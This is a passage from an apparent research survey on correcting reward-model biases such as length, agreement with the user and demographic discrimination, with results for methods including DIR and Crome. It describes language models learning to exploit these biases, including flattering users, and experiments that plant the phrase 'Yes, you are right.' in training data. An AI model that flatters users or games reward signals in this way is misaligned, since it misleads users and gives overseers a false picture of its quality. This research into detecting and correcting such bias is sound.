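Early corrections dealt only with length bias. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that Shen and colleagues used a product of experts to correct it in 2023. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two output layers and uses only the one for content quality when training the language model.

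Wang and colleagues named four biases in advance: agreement with the user, length, links between a topic and a label, and demographic discrimination. They sort responses into groups by the bias feature, for example by length, and add a penalty when the distribution of rewards differs between groups:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

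Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in group $m$, and MMD measures the distance between two distributions. One version compares all responses at once, and a *conditional* version compares preferred and rejected responses separately.

To create a bias toward agreeing with the user, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." so that it opened the preferred response in 80% of pairs. After ordinary training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled responses for 93% of test prompts. The conditional penalty reduced this share to 20%.

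Each of the four biases had its own experiment, so the results don't show whether correcting one raised another. But the discrimination experiment covered gender, race and age together. On questions that test for implicit discrimination, the conditional penalty lowered the score for age from 0.26 to 0.06 and for race from 0.23 to 0.18, but raised it for gender from 0.18 to 0.26. The unconditional version lowered all three. The scores have no margins of error, so the rise for gender is only a hint that reducing some biases may increase another.

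Li, Cheng and colleagues tested a joint correction for length and agreement. Their method, DIR, adds a small classifier for each bias. One tries to tell from the reward model's internal representations which of two responses is longer, and the other which one contains a planted flattering phrase. The reward model learns to predict people's preferences while making both classifiers fail:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda_{\text{length}}\,L_{\text{length}} + \lambda_{\text{agreement}}\,L_{\text{agreement}}.$$

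Both weights were 1. In principle, two overlapping penalties of this kind should not reverse a bias the way two overlapping experts can, because once a classifier fails to predict the bias feature, there is no more information about it to remove. The penalties can still remove useful information that is tied to a bias feature.

Li and colleagues added the phrase to 40% or 80% of the training data, placing it in the preferred response 70% of the time. The flattery test adds the phrase to the worse response in each pair. RM-Bench is a general test of reward models. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

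| Data with planted phrase | Biases corrected | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy on flattery test (%) | RM-Bench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 0.481 | 82.6 | 67.25 |
| 40% | Length | 0.424 | – | 68.44 |
| 40% | Agreement | – | 88.6 | – |
| 40% | Both | 0.445 | 84.4 | 69.96 |
| 80% | None | 0.467 | 79.7 | 65.76 |
| 80% | Length | 0.408 | – | 68.53 |
| 80% | Agreement | – | 86.2 | – |
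| 80% | Both | 0.424 | 85.1 | 68.85 |

The joint correction does better than no correction on both biases, but it helps less with each bias than correcting for that bias alone. When the phrase appears in 40% of the data, correcting for flattery alone gains 6.0 points on the flattery test, while the joint correction gains only 1.8. When the phrase appears in 80%, the gains are 6.5 and 5.4 points. The results don't include the tests that would reveal a conflict, such as how a reward model corrected only for length handles flattery.

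This experiment did not correct for formatting bias. RM-Bench partly tests for it, because in its hardest pairs the worse response has the more attractive length or formatting. With the phrase in 40% of the data, accuracy on those pairs rose from 39.9% to 44.3% with the length correction and to 46.9% with both corrections. Length and formatting vary together in those pairs, so the gain may come from length alone. Li and colleagues also tested the joint version only on fixed responses, so these results cannot show what a language model would learn to exploit if trained against it.

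Newer methods cover longer lists of biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) considers five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs. A bias toward agreeing with the user may be harder to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this bias in all five reward models tested. It lies along the same direction in the model's internal representations as the reward signal, so deleting that direction would also delete information about quality.

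### Are length and agreement linked?

The effect of correcting several biases at once depends on how they occur together, and the evidence on length and agreement is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty might therefore encourage agreement, although their training runs showed no significant effect of this kind.

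They also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a language model to exploit either long-windedness or agreement increased both. In that case, correcting for one might help with the other.

Length is also partly a core feature, since some questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues, as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, found that two length corrections more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Correcting for length and agreement together could remove even more of the useful signal that the two share.

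When a method is meant to correct several biases, Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring each of them in the trained language model's responses, along with biases the method does not target. Even then, a good result only rules out one bias replacing another among the features measured.

### Corrections that do not start from a list

An alternative is to teach the reward model what quality consists of, without naming any bias. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

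1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites responses to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. Pairs of responses are matched with an unrelated prompt, so that neither answers it. The reward model learns to score the two equally, whatever their length or style.

The method still depends on outside knowledge, because the language model in step 1 supplies the core features.

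Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on 23 kinds of changes that preserve a response's meaning, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation and added irrelevant text. Crome had not trained on any of them, and it was more accurate than the baselines on 21, or on 18 when a weaker language model did the rewriting. But the improvement in robustness was modest. Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% between the standard test and the altered responses, compared with 21.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method.

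On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome scored 87.8%, RRM 82.5% and ordinary training 81.2%. However, Crome scored lower than RRM on the hard conversation questions (65.8% against 69.2%) in the usual version of the reward model, with the same underlying language model.

Srivastava and colleagues also let each reward model choose the best of several responses. With 4 responses to choose from, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and RRM's in 14%. With 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. A reward model's biases can do more harm when it chooses from more responses, so the growing lead is encouraging. But the language model that wrote the responses was not trained on the reward, and the comparison doesn't show which biases Crome reduced.

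*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases before correcting them. It identified six likely ways to exploit a reward model from 50 scored pairs of responses, then used these six to build training data for correcting three reward models. As with bias discovery in images, a bias that does not appear in the sample can go uncorrected.

### Prompted language models

Language models can also pick up bias features from a prompt. In *in-context learning*, the prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model applies their pattern to a new case without changing its parameters. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the shortcuts models take in this setting and divides them into two kinds. Some are preferences from earlier training, such as favouring common labels or the first answer option. Others come from the examples in the prompt, including the negation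 and word-overlap clues familiar from MNLI.

Using a larger model does not reliably prevent shortcuts. Several studies in the survey found that larger models were more prone to both kinds, possibly because they learn more from the examples they are given.

There is little evidence on how these features interact. Song and colleagues suggest that preferences from earlier training may help a model pick up bias features from the prompt, but this does not measure a conflict. If they are right, balancing the examples in a prompt might not be enough, because it leaves the earlier preferences in place. An experiment could test this by varying two clues independently in the examples, as UrbanCars does with background and object, and checking whether removing one clue lowers accuracy on cases where the other misleads.
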